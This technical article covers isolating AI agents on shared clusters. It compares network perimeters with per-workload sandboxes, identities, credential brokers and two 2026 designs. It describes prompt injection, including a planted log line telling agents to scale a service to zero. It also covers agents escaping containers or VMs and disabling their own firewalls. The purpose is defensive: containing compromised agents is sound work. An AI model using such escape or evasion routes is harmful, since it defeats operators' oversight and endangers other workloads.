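# Network-level and workload-level isolation for AI agents

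## Agents, workloads and the two kinds of boundary

Network-level isolation and workload-level isolation are two ways to limit what an AI agent can reach on the computers where it runs. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code and act on computer systems. Operators run many agents on shared machines, for instance to test a model on programming problems, and must decide where to put the security checks. They can draw one boundary around a group of machines and trust whatever is inside it (network-level isolation), or draw a boundary around each running agent and grant no trust based on location (workload-level isolation). Companies argued for years about the same choice for employees' laptops and office networks, and incidents that the AI developer OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face reported in 2026 reopened it for agents.

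### One agent among a thousand

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model outputs text that requests a tool call, such as running a command. A surrounding program, the agent runtime, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

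Suppose an operator assigns each of a thousand agents a different software bug to fix. Each attempt is a workload, which is a running job with its code, data and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to other systems). Workloads run on hosts, which are physical or virtual machines. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing such jobs, calls a host a node. Suppose also that there are fifty hosts, each running twenty workloads, and that the operator manages them as one system, called a cluster. The agents also need a few shared services, which are systems that many workloads can reach, such as a mirror for downloading software packages and a store for their results.

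One of the agents now installs a package containing hidden malicious code. When the code runs, its author controls the workload. The workload is then compromised, meaning that someone or something other than the operator decides what it does. An agent that strays from its task with no attacker involved also counts as compromised, because the operator has still lost control.

The attacker immediately holds the workload's own files and credentials. No boundary prevents that, since the agent needed them to do its job. Boundaries matter for what lies further out, which includes the 19 other workloads on the same host, the host's own credentials, the shared services, the 980 workloads on other hosts, and the internet. Lateral movement is the use of one compromised system to gain access to others, and the blast radius is everything an attacker can reach after one compromise. If an agent's only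 job was to work on one bug, a blast radius much larger than that bug's files is hard to justify, because the task doesn't require access to other workloads.

How far the attacker gets depends on where the operator has put the trust boundaries. Systems must check requests that cross a trust boundary, but they accept some requests from inside it unchecked. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the area inside a boundary to an airport boarding area. Passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mix with staff and aircrew, and everyone there counts as trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply any further rule to what happens past it. Similarly, if two workloads in a cluster are on the same side of the checking device, their messages to each other never pass through it. Rose and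 colleagues conclude that the trusted area has to be as small as possible.

### What each boundary promises

A network-level boundary encloses a group of machines, restricts traffic across its edge, and treats the machines inside as trusted because of their location. In the example, the operator would draw it around all fifty hosts, so that nothing on the internet can open a connection to them and egress, the network traffic leaving the environment, goes only to approved destinations. Both restrictions are useful, and the limit on egress may well stop the hostile package from sending stolen files to its author. But the attacker in the example is already inside the boundary, which does not protect the workloads inside it from one another.

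A workload-level boundary encloses a single workload, with its own limits on execution, network access, identity and credentials. It is meant to ensure that control of one workload gives no access to another. In a May 2024 description of BeyondProd, the security architecture of its own production systems, Google states that a compromised service "can't affect the security of another workload running on the same host". Google then makes a weaker claim, that this isolation "helps to limit the blast radius of a compromise". An operator would do better to plan on the weaker claim, because the stronger one holds only as long as the enforcing software has no flaws and is configured correctly.

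Even in its strong form, the promise does not cover what a workload does with access that the operator gave it on purpose. If every agent in the example is allowed to write to the package mirror, a compromised agent can leave a malicious package there for the other 999 to download without crossing any boundary between workloads.

An operator can use both kinds of boundary at once, as Google does. Its BeyondProd document calls the perimeter a continuing "security best practice", and Google keeps a layer of servers at the edge of its network, partly to absorb floods of hostile traffic. The two approaches differ in what access a workload should get for being inside the perimeter.

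Whether a boundary is network-level or workload-level depends on what it encloses, not on the device that enforces it. People often classify by device instead, putting firewalls, which block or allow traffic by rule, under "network" and containers and virtual machines under "workload". But a firewall rule that an operator writes for one workload, listing the two addresses that workload may contact, is a workload-level control. A virtual machine with fifty agents inside, all sharing one set of files and keys, does not protect those agents from one another.

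Google's *Mapping BeyondProd security principles to the blueprint* shows how the same control can serve different purposes. It lists firewall policy once for traffic that arrives from outside through a load balancer, and again under the principle of "no inherent mutual trust between services". The second entry limits which channels may reach a cluster, so judged by what it encloses, it is still a boundary around a group, though a smaller one. A different item on the same list, a software layer that authenticates each service to the others, separates individual services.

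The test also applies to the service that receives a request. Suppose each of the thousand agents runs its code in an excellent sandbox, a restricted environment, but the results store accepts any request from an address inside the cluster. Access to the store then depends on network location. The BeyondProd document says that trust in a service should depend on its identity, the origin of its code and the hardware it runs on, rather than on an IP address or hostname.

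### From the corporate perimeter to zero trust

Corporate computing ordinarily relied on network-level trust. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) repeat the usual comparison with a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge has ready access to everything inside. They concede that this arrangement works well enough when all employees work only in company-owned buildings.

One organised objection came from the Jericho Forum, a group of security staff from large organisations. People from Airbus, BP, Rolls-Royce and Royal Mail contributed to its founding statement, *Visioning White Paper* (Bleech, 2005). It described security as a series of "concentric walls" around private networks and argued that this would have to change, perhaps radically. The reasons were mostly commercial. Companies wanted to trade and collaborate over the open internet, outsource more of their work,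 and stop paying to extend private networks to every new partner. The Forum called the alternative de-perimeterisation. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023), a history of the movement, lists pressures more directly related to security: firewalls had become hard to maintain as traffic grew in volume and variety, and the interiors of networks were vulnerable.

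Version 1.2 of the Jericho Forum's *Commandments*, issued in May 2007, stated the principle in a form that fits agents quite well. Boundary firewalls could still provide basic protection, but individual systems and data would have to be able to protect themselves, and an asset is generally easier to protect "the closer protection is provided". In October 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced that the Forum had done its job and that de-perimeterisation was now an established "fact". This was the organisers' own verdict, based on how widely the industry understood and quoted the idea, and it does not show that companies had rebuilt their networks.

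Meanwhile, Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* (2010) that in mid-December 2009 it had detected an attack on its corporate infrastructure in which the intruders stole intellectual property. Google said the same campaign, which the security industry calls Operation Aurora, had targeted at least twenty other large companies. The website *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the start of BeyondCorp, Google's replacement for its trusted office network, to that attack. The link is plausible, and other accounts repeat it, but the 2010 disclosure mentions only unspecified "architectural improvements", and Ward and Beyer do not mention the attack. They base their argument on mobile staff, cloud services and Google's experience that faith in a safe internal network is "misplaced".

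Ward and Beyer illustrate the new arrangement with an engineer who opens an internal code review tool. The request goes to a proxy that faces the public internet, whether the engineer is in a Google office or a coffee shop. The laptop presents a certificate that identifies it as a Google-managed device, and the engineer logs in with a password and a second factor. The system then checks, on every request, that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the device is in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level. Being in a Google building gives the engineer no extra access, and a laptop there joins an "unprivileged network" that closely resembles an outside one.

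BeyondCorp dealt with people and their laptops. Google applied the same reasoning to the programs in its data centres with BeyondProd, which is a closer precedent for agents in a cluster. Google's *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd* dates the BeyondProd white paper to 2019.

NIST's publication followed in August 2020 under the name "zero trust", which Rose and colleagues credit to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. An organisation that adopts zero trust assumes that an attacker is already on its network and grants no trust based on physical or network location alone, though location may still be one of several attributes used to decide on a request. Rose and colleagues write that once attackers breach a perimeter, "further lateral movement is unhindered". This is slightly too strong for most real networks, where internal systems also require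 passwords, but the perimeter itself does nothing to slow an attacker who is past it. Although the Jericho Forum had declared the matter closed seven years earlier, Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run a mixture of perimeter and zero trust security.

### Why agents strain the older assumption

This reasoning was developed for employees and for servers running reviewed software. Trust based on network location was doubtful even for them, and agents weaken the case for it further.

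Agents run generated code by design. In Google's BeyondProd, one service can trust another partly because an automated check confirms, before deployment, that a second engineer reviewed each change to the code and that dedicated machines built the program. This check can establish where an agent's runtime came from, but it does not cover a script that the agent writes after deployment and runs moments later. Google's rule is to put code that originates outside the company behind stronger layers of isolation. Agent-written code seems to belong in that category, though the BeyondProd document does not discuss agents. Pirch and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, as also able to install third-party extensions and even modify its own code.

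Agents may also follow hostile instructions in their input, an attack known as prompt injection. A bug report, a web page or a package's documentation reaches the model as text, just as the operator's instructions do. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of the OpenClaw type and found that all four feed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Written security rules do not fix this, because only the model interprets them and later text can override them. An attacker can therefore compromise an agent without exploiting a software flaw, and a paragraph in a file the agent reads may be enough. The study covers assistants on users' own systems and excludes coding agents in more tightly controlled environments, so its detailed findings do not carry over to a cluster. Agents on a cluster probably have the same kind of shared context, though, because any agent built on the loop described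 above feeds the results of its tools back to the model.

A hijacked agent still holds its genuine credentials, so a service that checks only the caller's identity will let its requests through. Pirch and colleagues respond by treating the model as an untrusted actor, as an operating system treats a user, and requiring its every action to go through another component. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) at Google propose authorising each action on each resource, instead of granting access to a whole application, and taking into account what the person or agent is supposed to be working on. They report better detection of access abuse in early internal deployments but give no figures.

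That proposal may suit agents better than it suits staff. An employee uses dozens of systems in ways nobody can list in advance. But an operator who assigns one bug to one agent knows roughly which files and services the work requires, and can delete the whole environment afterwards.

Operators often run many copies of one model as agents. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a compromise and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a thousand runs would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But copies of a model are unlikely to be independent. A sentence that misleads one copy has a fair chance of misleading others that read it, so many batches may have no compromises while another has dozens. The strength of this effect will vary because the copies work on different tasks and their outputs are partly random. At this scale, an operator has to expect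 compromised agents, sometimes several at once, and all of them will be on the same side of any boundary that encloses the whole cluster.

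## How each boundary is built

### A boundary around a group of machines

To enclose the fifty hosts in the example, an operator would usually start with a private network, a range of addresses that machines on the internet can't contact directly. The operator can split it into subnets, perhaps one for the agents' hosts and another for the package mirror and results store, and place a gateway firewall where traffic leaves each subnet. The firewall's basic rules match traffic by source and destination address, protocol, and port, a number that identifies which program on the receiving machine should get the traffic. Traffic between two hosts on the same subnet doesn't pass through the firewall, and traffic between two workloads on one host may not even use the physical network.

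Cloud providers often attach a firewall to each machine, but this may not create a finer boundary than a network-level one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its version a security group. A machine whose owner doesn't choose a group joins the default one. Under the rules in AWS's *Default security groups for your VPCs*, a member of that group accepts inbound traffic on every port and protocol from every other member. In AWS's example, two virtual machines can reach each other freely, while the internet gateway can't open a connection to either. The boundary is still network-level because the rule allows traffic from any member of the group.

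A virtual private network (VPN) extends the group to machines elsewhere. A VPN gateway authenticates a user or device, mainly when it connects, and carries its traffic through an encrypted tunnel into the private network. According to NETSCOUT's *Interpreting NIST SP 800-207*, users who logged in this way often got broad access to the network. NETSCOUT sells network security products, so it has an interest in describing VPNs this way. An operator can configure a VPN to let each member reach only a few addresses. Without such rules, a host that joins a VPN to use one internal system can contact all the others, and so can anyone who takes over that host.

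The operator controls outbound traffic with an egress allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. A list of numeric addresses quickly goes out of date because large online services keep changing theirs, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) requires rules that name destinations by hostname. Another option is a proxy, a server that makes outside connections for the machines behind it. A proxy can check the hostname and, if it decrypts the traffic, the whole request. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends tight allowlists. It also recommends restricting which servers may answer DNS lookups (the queries that turn hostnames into addresses), because a lookup can itself carry data out.

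An allowlist shared by a group of agents has to include every destination that any member needs. If one agent in a group of 1,000 needs a code-hosting site, the other 999 can reach it too. Hostname rules also can't restrict which account on an approved service receives the data. An approved intermediary may be able to reach destinations that the workload is forbidden to contact directly, which gives the workload an indirect route to them, called a transitive path.

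### Kubernetes is open inside by default

Kubernetes runs work in pods, each made up of one or more containers that run together on a host. In the example, each agent would have its own pod. According to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, every pod in a cluster can communicate with every other pod by default, and the traffic is unencrypted. Under the rules in Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod accepts all inbound connections until a policy selects it for inbound traffic, and it can open any outbound connection until a policy selects it for outbound traffic. In a cluster with no policies, the hostile package from the example could contact all 999 other agents at once.

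This default suits an application whose parts need to find and call one another. It still applies after operators divide the cluster into namespaces, though many assume otherwise. A namespace is mostly an administrative division. Two teams can each have an object called "database" if they use different namespaces, and administrators can attach policies, quotas and access rules to a namespace as a unit, but creating the namespace doesn't create those rules. Pods in different namespaces can still connect to each other and, by default, look up one another's services in the cluster's DNS.

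Administrators therefore have to add several controls before a namespace separates anything. They start with access rules for the Kubernetes API, the interface used to control the cluster, because a tenant (any party that shares the cluster, here each agent) that can edit another tenant's policies can switch them off. Network policies come next. Even with both in place, pods from different namespaces may run on the same host. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* concludes from this that the cluster is the only construct in Kubernetes that provides "a strong security boundary". An attacker who gains access to a host can read the secrets and storage volumes mounted there. The attacker can also impersonate the kubelet, the program Kubernetes uses to manage that host, and use its permissions to move to other hosts.

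AWS's conclusion applies to Kubernetes' own constructs, not to stronger barriers between the pod and the host. AWS lists microVMs among the measures that make it harder to gain access to the host. A simpler measure is to reserve certain hosts for each tenant, so that someone who escapes from a container finds only that tenant's data. Kubernetes' maintainers say this reduces disclosure risk only slightly, because the API and the kubelet's permissions still connect the hosts. Reserving hosts also suits agents poorly, because a thousand agents that don't trust one another would need a thousand hosts.

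A namespace for each workload is still useful because it gives the workload its own identity and a place to attach its own rules. Kubernetes' maintainers call this setup common practice.

### Starting one agent: which kernel its code reaches

Suppose the operator gives one agent its own boundary. The agent must read one code repository, download packages from the mirror, query the model and write a patch to the results store. The operator's software requests a new sandbox for it, and the first decision is how strongly to isolate the code in that sandbox from the host.

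The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Programs request access to these through system calls. If a system call triggers a flaw in the kernel, the calling program may gain control of the whole machine, so it matters which kernel receives the agent's calls. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, compared the main options in a talk on 1 July 2026 that the technology news site The Stack covered.

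The simplest option is to run the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the host. They call the host's kernel directly and can use whatever their user account can, including the host's files, without exploiting any flaw. One kernel flaw is enough to give them full control. NVIDIA's security testers observe that coding agents on developers' computers run with the developer's permissions. A filter in the agent's application doesn't help much, because it can inspect a command before it starts but can't control the other programs the command launches. Operating system features such as Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux restrict a process and everything it starts, but the host's kernel enforces them, so they fail if the kernel fails.

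A container also uses the host's kernel, but gives the process a restricted view of the machine. Linux namespaces, which are unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces, hide other processes, files and networks. Control groups limit processor time and memory, and seccomp can block selected system calls. One exploitable flaw in the shared kernel can defeat all of these protections. Even without a flaw, an operator can let a process escape by running the container with special privileges or mounting a host directory inside it. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* warns that separation by runc, the standard program for starting containers, may be weaker than separation between virtual machines.

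gVisor, an open-source tool that Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor and then find a way through the host's kernel or the restrictions around gVisor. The intermediate program can have flaws of its own, and Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, cite earlier work that found some in its handling of network traffic.

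In a microVM, the agent's code calls a complete guest kernel that only that virtual machine uses. An attacker who takes control of the guest kernel controls only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker must also defeat one part of the virtualisation layer: the hypervisor, which uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate; the virtual machine monitor, a host program that runs the guest; or the simulated disk and network devices that the monitor provides. The agent's code cannot call the host's kernel directly, but that kernel still does work on the guest's behalf. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the agent's code cannot reach the host's kernel.

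Bhardwaj preferred microVMs, but said that escaping them is harder, not impossible. Abdollahi and colleagues note that agents have escaped both virtual machines and containers by exploiting implementation bugs and misconfigurations. The number of things that must fail before an agent can escape is a reasonable guide to which design is stronger, but it doesn't give the probability of an escape. Prasakis points out that security also depends on the implementation, and doesn't say whether a microVM is stronger than Seatbelt, because that depends on the kind of attack.

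The isolation a virtual machine provides depends on what runs inside it. NVIDIA describes an arrangement in which each Kubernetes host is a virtual machine that belongs to one tenant and may run many workloads. If twenty agents run as containers on one such host, the virtual machine separates them from other hosts, but only the containers separate them from one another. Kata Containers, an open-source system, instead starts a small virtual machine for each pod. According to Podala Narasimha, Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service offers Kata and Google's offers gVisor, while AWS had no managed equivalent in late 2026, so its customers had to install and patch the isolation software themselves.

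The rest of the sandbox's configuration closes routes that don't involve the kernel. In Podala Narasimha's sample, the code runs as an unprivileged user on a read-only system disk. The sandbox is limited to one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of scratch space, which keeps one agent from using up resources that other agents need. A cryptographic hash fixes which software image the sandbox starts from. The sandbox contains no token for the Kubernetes API, although Kubernetes normally places one in every pod.

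### Network rules for a single sandbox

The sandbox needs network rules before the agent starts. A default-deny policy selects every pod in a namespace and lists no permitted connections, so the pods can't open any connections and can accept almost none. The operator then allows the connections the job requires, which for this agent are to DNS, the package mirror, the model and the results store. A connection between two pods works only if the sender's outbound rules and the receiver's inbound rules both allow it.

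Kubernetes' network rules only add permissions. If any policy allows a connection, no other standard policy can block it, so one broad rule can undo a careful set of narrow ones. Kubernetes' maintainers suggest starting from default-deny, then allowing communication within a namespace. That is reasonable when one team's cooperating services share a namespace. If all thousand agents share one, the same rule lets every agent contact every other, and the boundary is again around the group rather than around each agent.

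Network rules are safer when enforced from outside the sandbox, because an attacker with administrator rights inside it could delete them. In Kubernetes, a network plugin enforces network policies, normally from the host, and the agent can't change them unless it has permission through the Kubernetes API. But a cluster accepts policies even if it has no plugin that supports them, and they then have no effect. Kubernetes' maintainers also warn that a pod may start unprotected if it launches before the plugin has processed a new policy. An operator can avoid these problems by installing the policies first and testing that a forbidden connection fails before any agent runs.

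Standard network policies leave some gaps even when they work. They filter by address and port but can't inspect the request itself, they don't log blocked connections, and they can't force traffic through a common gateway. They also can't block traffic between a pod and its own host, so all twenty workloads on a host may be able to reach a service that listens there, and that service needs its own protection.

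Some plugins, such as Cilium, add hostname rules. Podala Narasimha's sample Cilium policy lets an agent reach only DNS, a gateway for its tools and one model service. The separate sandboxes that run generated code normally get no outside access. The sample policy allows lookups of any name, so some data could still leave in DNS queries unless the DNS server filters them.

Microsegmentation uses network tools to draw a boundary around each workload. Some products control the firewall in each machine's operating system from a central server, and others filter traffic in the hypervisor. For ordinary servers, the choice is largely about convenience. But an agent may take over its own operating system and could then turn off a firewall there, while rules in the hypervisor or on the host would still apply. Microsegmentation alone doesn't stop an escape to the host, and someone who controls the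 host may be able to change the rules for every workload on it.

### Proving which workload is calling

A network rule controls whether a request reaches the results store. The store must also identify which of the thousand agents sent the request, so that each agent can write only its own patch. The sender's address is poor evidence of identity because Kubernetes assigns pod addresses temporarily and unpredictably. A password shared by all the agents shows that the caller has the password, but not which agent it is.

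Workload identity gives each running job its own credential. Podala Narasimha recommends the open standard SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) for identity across several clusters. Under SPIFFE, a workload has a structured name, which might combine the operator's domain, the word "agents" and the run number. A cryptographically signed document, often a certificate, links that name to the workload.

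In SPIRE, a common implementation of the standard, a program on each host first proves to a central server which host it is running on. When a workload requests an identity over a local connection, the program queries the operating system and Kubernetes for details of the calling process, such as its namespace and service account (the identity a pod uses with the cluster). If these details match an entry that the operator registered earlier, the workload receives a private key and a short-lived certificate, which SPIRE renews while the workload runs. The workload needs no password to obtain its first credential, so nobody has to store one in its software image.

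The workload uses the certificate for mutual authentication. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, the server proves its identity to the client. In mutual TLS, the client also proves its identity to the server, and each side must show that it holds the private key matching its certificate. This lets the results store identify the particular run that is connecting, and lets the agent confirm that it has reached the real store. The store must then apply a rule about what that run may write. Without one, any agent with a valid certificate from the cluster can still overwrite any other agent's patch.

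Agents that act for people need a further check. Suppose an agent is allowed to restart any service, and a junior employee who is allowed to restart only one asks it to restart another. If the agent uses its own permissions, the employee can use it to get around the limits on theirs. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Podala Narasimha's solution is to exchange the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and to permit only actions that both are allowed to take.

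A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential stays useful, but a hijacked agent keeps its genuine identity for as long as the run renews it. The method also depends on the execution boundary, because SPIRE relies on the host to identify the calling process. An attacker who controls the host can generally obtain the identities of the workloads on it.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent's hands

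Some services don't accept workload identities and require an API key or access token. The operator should limit each credential to the task. For example, a token for this agent might give read-only access to one repository for an hour. But if the token is stored in a file or environment variable inside the sandbox, any code that runs there can copy it, including the hostile package in the example.

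A credential broker keeps credentials out of the sandbox. The agent sends a request without the real credential, and the broker, which runs elsewhere, checks the request, adds the credential and forwards it. In Podala Narasimha's design, separate tool servers act as the broker. They get credentials from a secrets store and never include them in their responses. For example, the agent can ask a tool server to fetch a log but never sees the password for the logging system.

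Abdollahi and colleagues explain that OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents, instead gives the agent a placeholder key, which the agent uses as if it were real. The agent's traffic passes through a supervisor, a separate program that checks each connection against the operator's policy. If the destination is approved, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request over its own connection. A stolen placeholder is therefore useless elsewhere. The supervisor is a credential broker in the usual sense, but OpenShell uses the name "broker" for a different component, which runs inside the sandbox and only passes the agent's network requests to the supervisor.

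A broker protects the secret, but compromised code can still send any request the broker approves. If the real key can delete every repository and the broker checks only the hostname, an attacker can delete every repository without seeing the key. The key therefore still needs a narrow scope. Abdollahi and colleagues add that a remote service may accidentally return a credential in its response, for instance by repeating the request's headers. A broker that serves many agents also holds many secrets in one place, which makes it a valuable target. OpenShell starts a separate supervisor for each agent, which limits what one compromised supervisor can expose.

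### Deleting the sandbox

After the agent submits its patch, the operator deletes the sandbox and creates a new one for the next bug. Deleting it also removes anything an attacker left inside, such as altered programs or stolen files that haven't been sent out yet. A sandbox reused for several runs would carry these changes from one run to the next, which is why Podala Narasimha recommends a separate sandbox for each session. NVIDIA also advises operators to manage the sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it.

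Starting a fresh sandbox takes time, which may tempt operators to reuse old ones. Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project, addresses this by starting a pool of sandboxes in advance and assigning one when an agent needs it. This keeps runs separate as long as each sandbox in the pool is new. Bhardwaj's talk covered long-running agents that an operator can save, restore and split into branches. Restoring a saved checkpoint is less safe than using a new sandbox, because if someone compromised the agent before the save, every restored copy starts out compromised.

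Deletion also misses whatever the run left elsewhere. A Kubernetes storage volume can outlast the pod that used it, so the Kubernetes documentation advises setting shared storage classes to delete a volume on release. Packages in a shared mirror and entries in an agent's long-term memory also survive, and a later agent may read those entries as instructions. When a whole machine passes between tenants, NVIDIA asks operators to wipe its memory and local disks and to confirm that the firmware is in a known good state.

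When an operator has to stop a run early, Podala Narasimha's emergency procedure revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its pod, ends its sessions with the tool gateway and applies a network policy that quarantines it. The quarantine shouldn't be the only step, because whether a new policy affects open connections depends on the Kubernetes network plugin, and an attacker's existing connection might survive. Shutting down the pod ends that connection but also destroys evidence, so investigators will need logs from outside the sandbox.

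### Two designs from late 2026

Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, combines most of these mechanisms in an architecture for agents that help run a Kubernetes cluster. These agents read logs, diagnose faults and restart services, so they have far more access than an agent that fixes a single bug. Narasimha assumes that an attacker who gets hostile text into the agent's input can choose all its later actions. The architecture has seven layers: identity, authorisation, execution, network, tool control, protection of data and secrets, and runtime detection. Rules on human approval and spending apply across all of them.

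The agent has no network route to the Kubernetes API. It must send each action to a gateway, which checks the arguments as well as the tool name, because scaling a service to five replicas may be harmless but scaling it to zero may cause an outage. A tool server behind the gateway holds the credentials and sends the request to the Kubernetes API server, which checks it again under an admission policy before accepting the change.

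Podala Narasimha works through an attack that has to get past three controls. Someone writes a line into a log telling any agent that reads it to scale the checkout service to zero. The agent that reads the log can't change anything, and it summarises the log for a separate planning agent. If the hostile instruction still influences the planner, the gateway refuses to scale anything to zero. If the gateway is misconfigured, the admission policy should refuse the change.

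Such a count can be wrong in practice. An operator who copies the paper's sample policy would have two of the example's three controls, because the policy applies only to accounts in a namespace called "agents". The request to change the service comes from a tool server, whose account is in another namespace, so the policy would not check it. Podala Narasimha's component list does call for admission rules that cover the tool servers' accounts, so an operator who follows the list would close the gap.

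Podala Narasimha lists several remaining risks: policy drift, in which the many rules gradually become inconsistent; actions that comply with every rule and still do harm; flaws in the isolation software; and data that leaves through the model service, which the agent has to contact. The evaluation consists of reasoning about threats, with no measured attack rates and no tests by experts acting as attackers, so the case for the layers depends on how well established the individual mechanisms are.

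The architecture also trusts the host's kernel, to an extent that depends on the chosen sandbox. *Airlock*, by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, addresses the possibility that this trust is misplaced. In an ordinary OpenShell installation, the agent and its supervisor may run in two containers on one host. An agent that escapes to the host can interfere with the supervisor, change the policy, take the real credentials and alter the logs. Putting both in one virtual machine would protect them from the host but leave the supervisor exposed to the agent.

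Abdollahi and colleagues give each agent two virtual machines. One contains the agent and its tools, and the other, the Airlock VM, contains the supervisor, the policy, the credentials and the logging service. Both are confidential virtual machines, so the processor and its trusted firmware prevent even the host's operating system from reading or changing their memory. The prototype uses Arm's version of this technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture.

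The agent's machine can reach the network and disk storage only through two simulated devices, one for connections and one for files, which the Airlock VM operates. Trusted firmware sets up a region of memory that only these two machines can access and prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. An attacker with full control of the agent's kernel can send any request through the two devices, but every request still has to pass the policy in the Airlock VM.

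When the agent opens a web connection, a small program in its sandbox passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request, opens the connection from the Airlock VM's network interface and replaces the fake credential with the real one. An attacker who compromises the small program gains nothing, because the supervisor treats everything from the agent's machine as untrusted. A separate check covers file requests from every program on the agent's machine. If the agent found another way onto the network, the credentials would still be in the Airlock VM.

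The Airlock VM also records what the agent does and copies the records to an external append-only ledger. It allows a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has confirmed the record, but file operations proceed without waiting for confirmation. If an attacker takes over the Airlock VM, the policy and credentials are compromised and new records can't be trusted. The attacker still can't rewrite confirmed records, though records of file operations from the last few seconds before the takeover may be missing.

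If each of the twenty agents on one host had its own Airlock pair, an attacker who escaped and took control of the host could stop all the machines from running, but couldn't simply read their memory or take their credentials. Abdollahi and colleagues don't test a host with many pairs. Their guarantee also depends on the processor, the firmware and all the software in the Airlock VM, which has to handle hostile requests without error. The guarantee excludes physical attacks and denial of service, and the design reduces hidden signalling between the agent and the host but doesn't eliminate it.

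Airlock remains a prototype. No commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so the team tested its functions in an emulator and its speed on a development board that imitates the missing hardware. Agent tasks on the board took 7% longer on average. Versions for Intel and AMD processors would need further work.

The two designs deal with different weaknesses. Airlock keeps enforcing the policy after the agent takes over its own operating system, but doesn't check how the agent uses a permitted service. If the policy allows requests to a cluster's control interface, Airlock by itself would let through the one that scales the checkout service to zero. Podala Narasimha's gateway would stop that request, but he assumes that the attacker hasn't taken over the infrastructure it runs on. An operator could put the gateway behind an Airlock VM, and Abdollahi and colleagues say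 that their system can work alongside checks on tool calls, but neither paper tests that combination.

### The mechanisms side by side

| Mechanism | What it encloses | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private network or subnet with a gateway firewall | A group of machines | Forbidden connections across its edge | Traffic between members |
| VPN | A group that includes remote machines | Connections from users and devices that fail the login | Whatever the network lets a member reach after login |
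| Shared egress allowlist or proxy | All machines behind it | Connections to destinations outside the list | Misuse of approved destinations; transitive paths |
| Kubernetes namespace alone | A group of Kubernetes objects | Name clashes | Network traffic, DNS lookups and shared hosts |
| Plain process | One program, under a user account | Access that the account lacks | Everything the account can use; the host's kernel |
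| Container | One set of processes | Ordinary access to the host's files and other processes | Flaws in the shared kernel; unsafe privileges or mounts |
| gVisor | One container or pod | Most direct calls to the host's kernel | Flaws in gVisor combined with a way through the host's defences |
| MicroVM | One guest kernel and everything that runs on it | Direct calls to the host's kernel | Flaws in the virtualisation layer; workloads inside the same machine |
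| Default-deny rules for each workload (microsegmentation) | One workload's connections | Contact with other workloads and unlisted services | Permitted services; the workload's own host |
| Workload identity with mutual TLS | One workload's requests | Impersonation by callers without the right key | A hijacked workload that uses its own identity |
| Credential broker | The secrets for one or more workloads | Direct copying of secrets from the sandbox | Harmful requests that the broker approves |
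| New sandbox for each run | One run's local files and processes | Changes that would carry over to the next run | Shared storage, caches and agent memory; harm during the run |
| Gateway for tool calls (Podala Narasimha) | An agent's actions through its tools | Forbidden tools and arguments | Permitted actions that are unwise; flaws in the gateway |
| Enforcer in a separate confidential VM (Abdollahi and colleagues) | One agent's network and file access | Policy bypass after the agent takes over its own kernel | Misuse of permitted services; flaws in the enforcer, firmware or processor |

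## How far one compromise spreads: the argument from reachability

Each control described so far blocks some routes through a cluster and leaves others open. To compare two combinations of controls, an operator has to work out what an attacker could still reach under each. The usual tool for this is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows.

### The cluster as a graph

The system can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its workloads, hosts, services and credentials. An edge points from A to B if control of A can give control of B. The blast radius of A is A plus every node an attacker can reach from it by following one or more edges.

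In the example of the thousand bug-fixing agents, the workload that installed the hostile package has an edge to every credential stored in its sandbox. If it runs in an ordinary container, it may also have an edge to its host, which has edges to all twenty workloads it runs. The edge from container to host is harder to cross because it requires a flaw or a configuration mistake, whereas someone who controls a host controls its containers more or less automatically.

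A network connection counts as an edge only if one end can use it to take over the other. An agent can send requests to the results store without controlling it, but the connection becomes an edge if the store has an exploitable flaw or executes commands it should reject. In the worst case, where every workload can take over every other, a cluster of 1,000 has 999,000 edges between workloads. Workload-level isolation is meant to remove all of these edges, which a firewall around the cluster leaves in place.

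Security researchers have drawn such graphs since the 1990s. Dacier and Deswarte's *Privilege Graph* (1994) proposed a way to find which transfers of privileges can lead to an unsafe state. The 2023 survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* lists the privilege graph as the first known type of attack graph. Each node is a set of privileges, and an edge from one node to another means that anyone with the first set can acquire the second. An early diagram reproduced in the survey has one edge for a password that another user can guess and another for a user who runs a program that someone else owns. Firewalls do little about either. The second edge applies directly to agents, since an agent that runs a downloaded package gives the package's author a way to control the agent.

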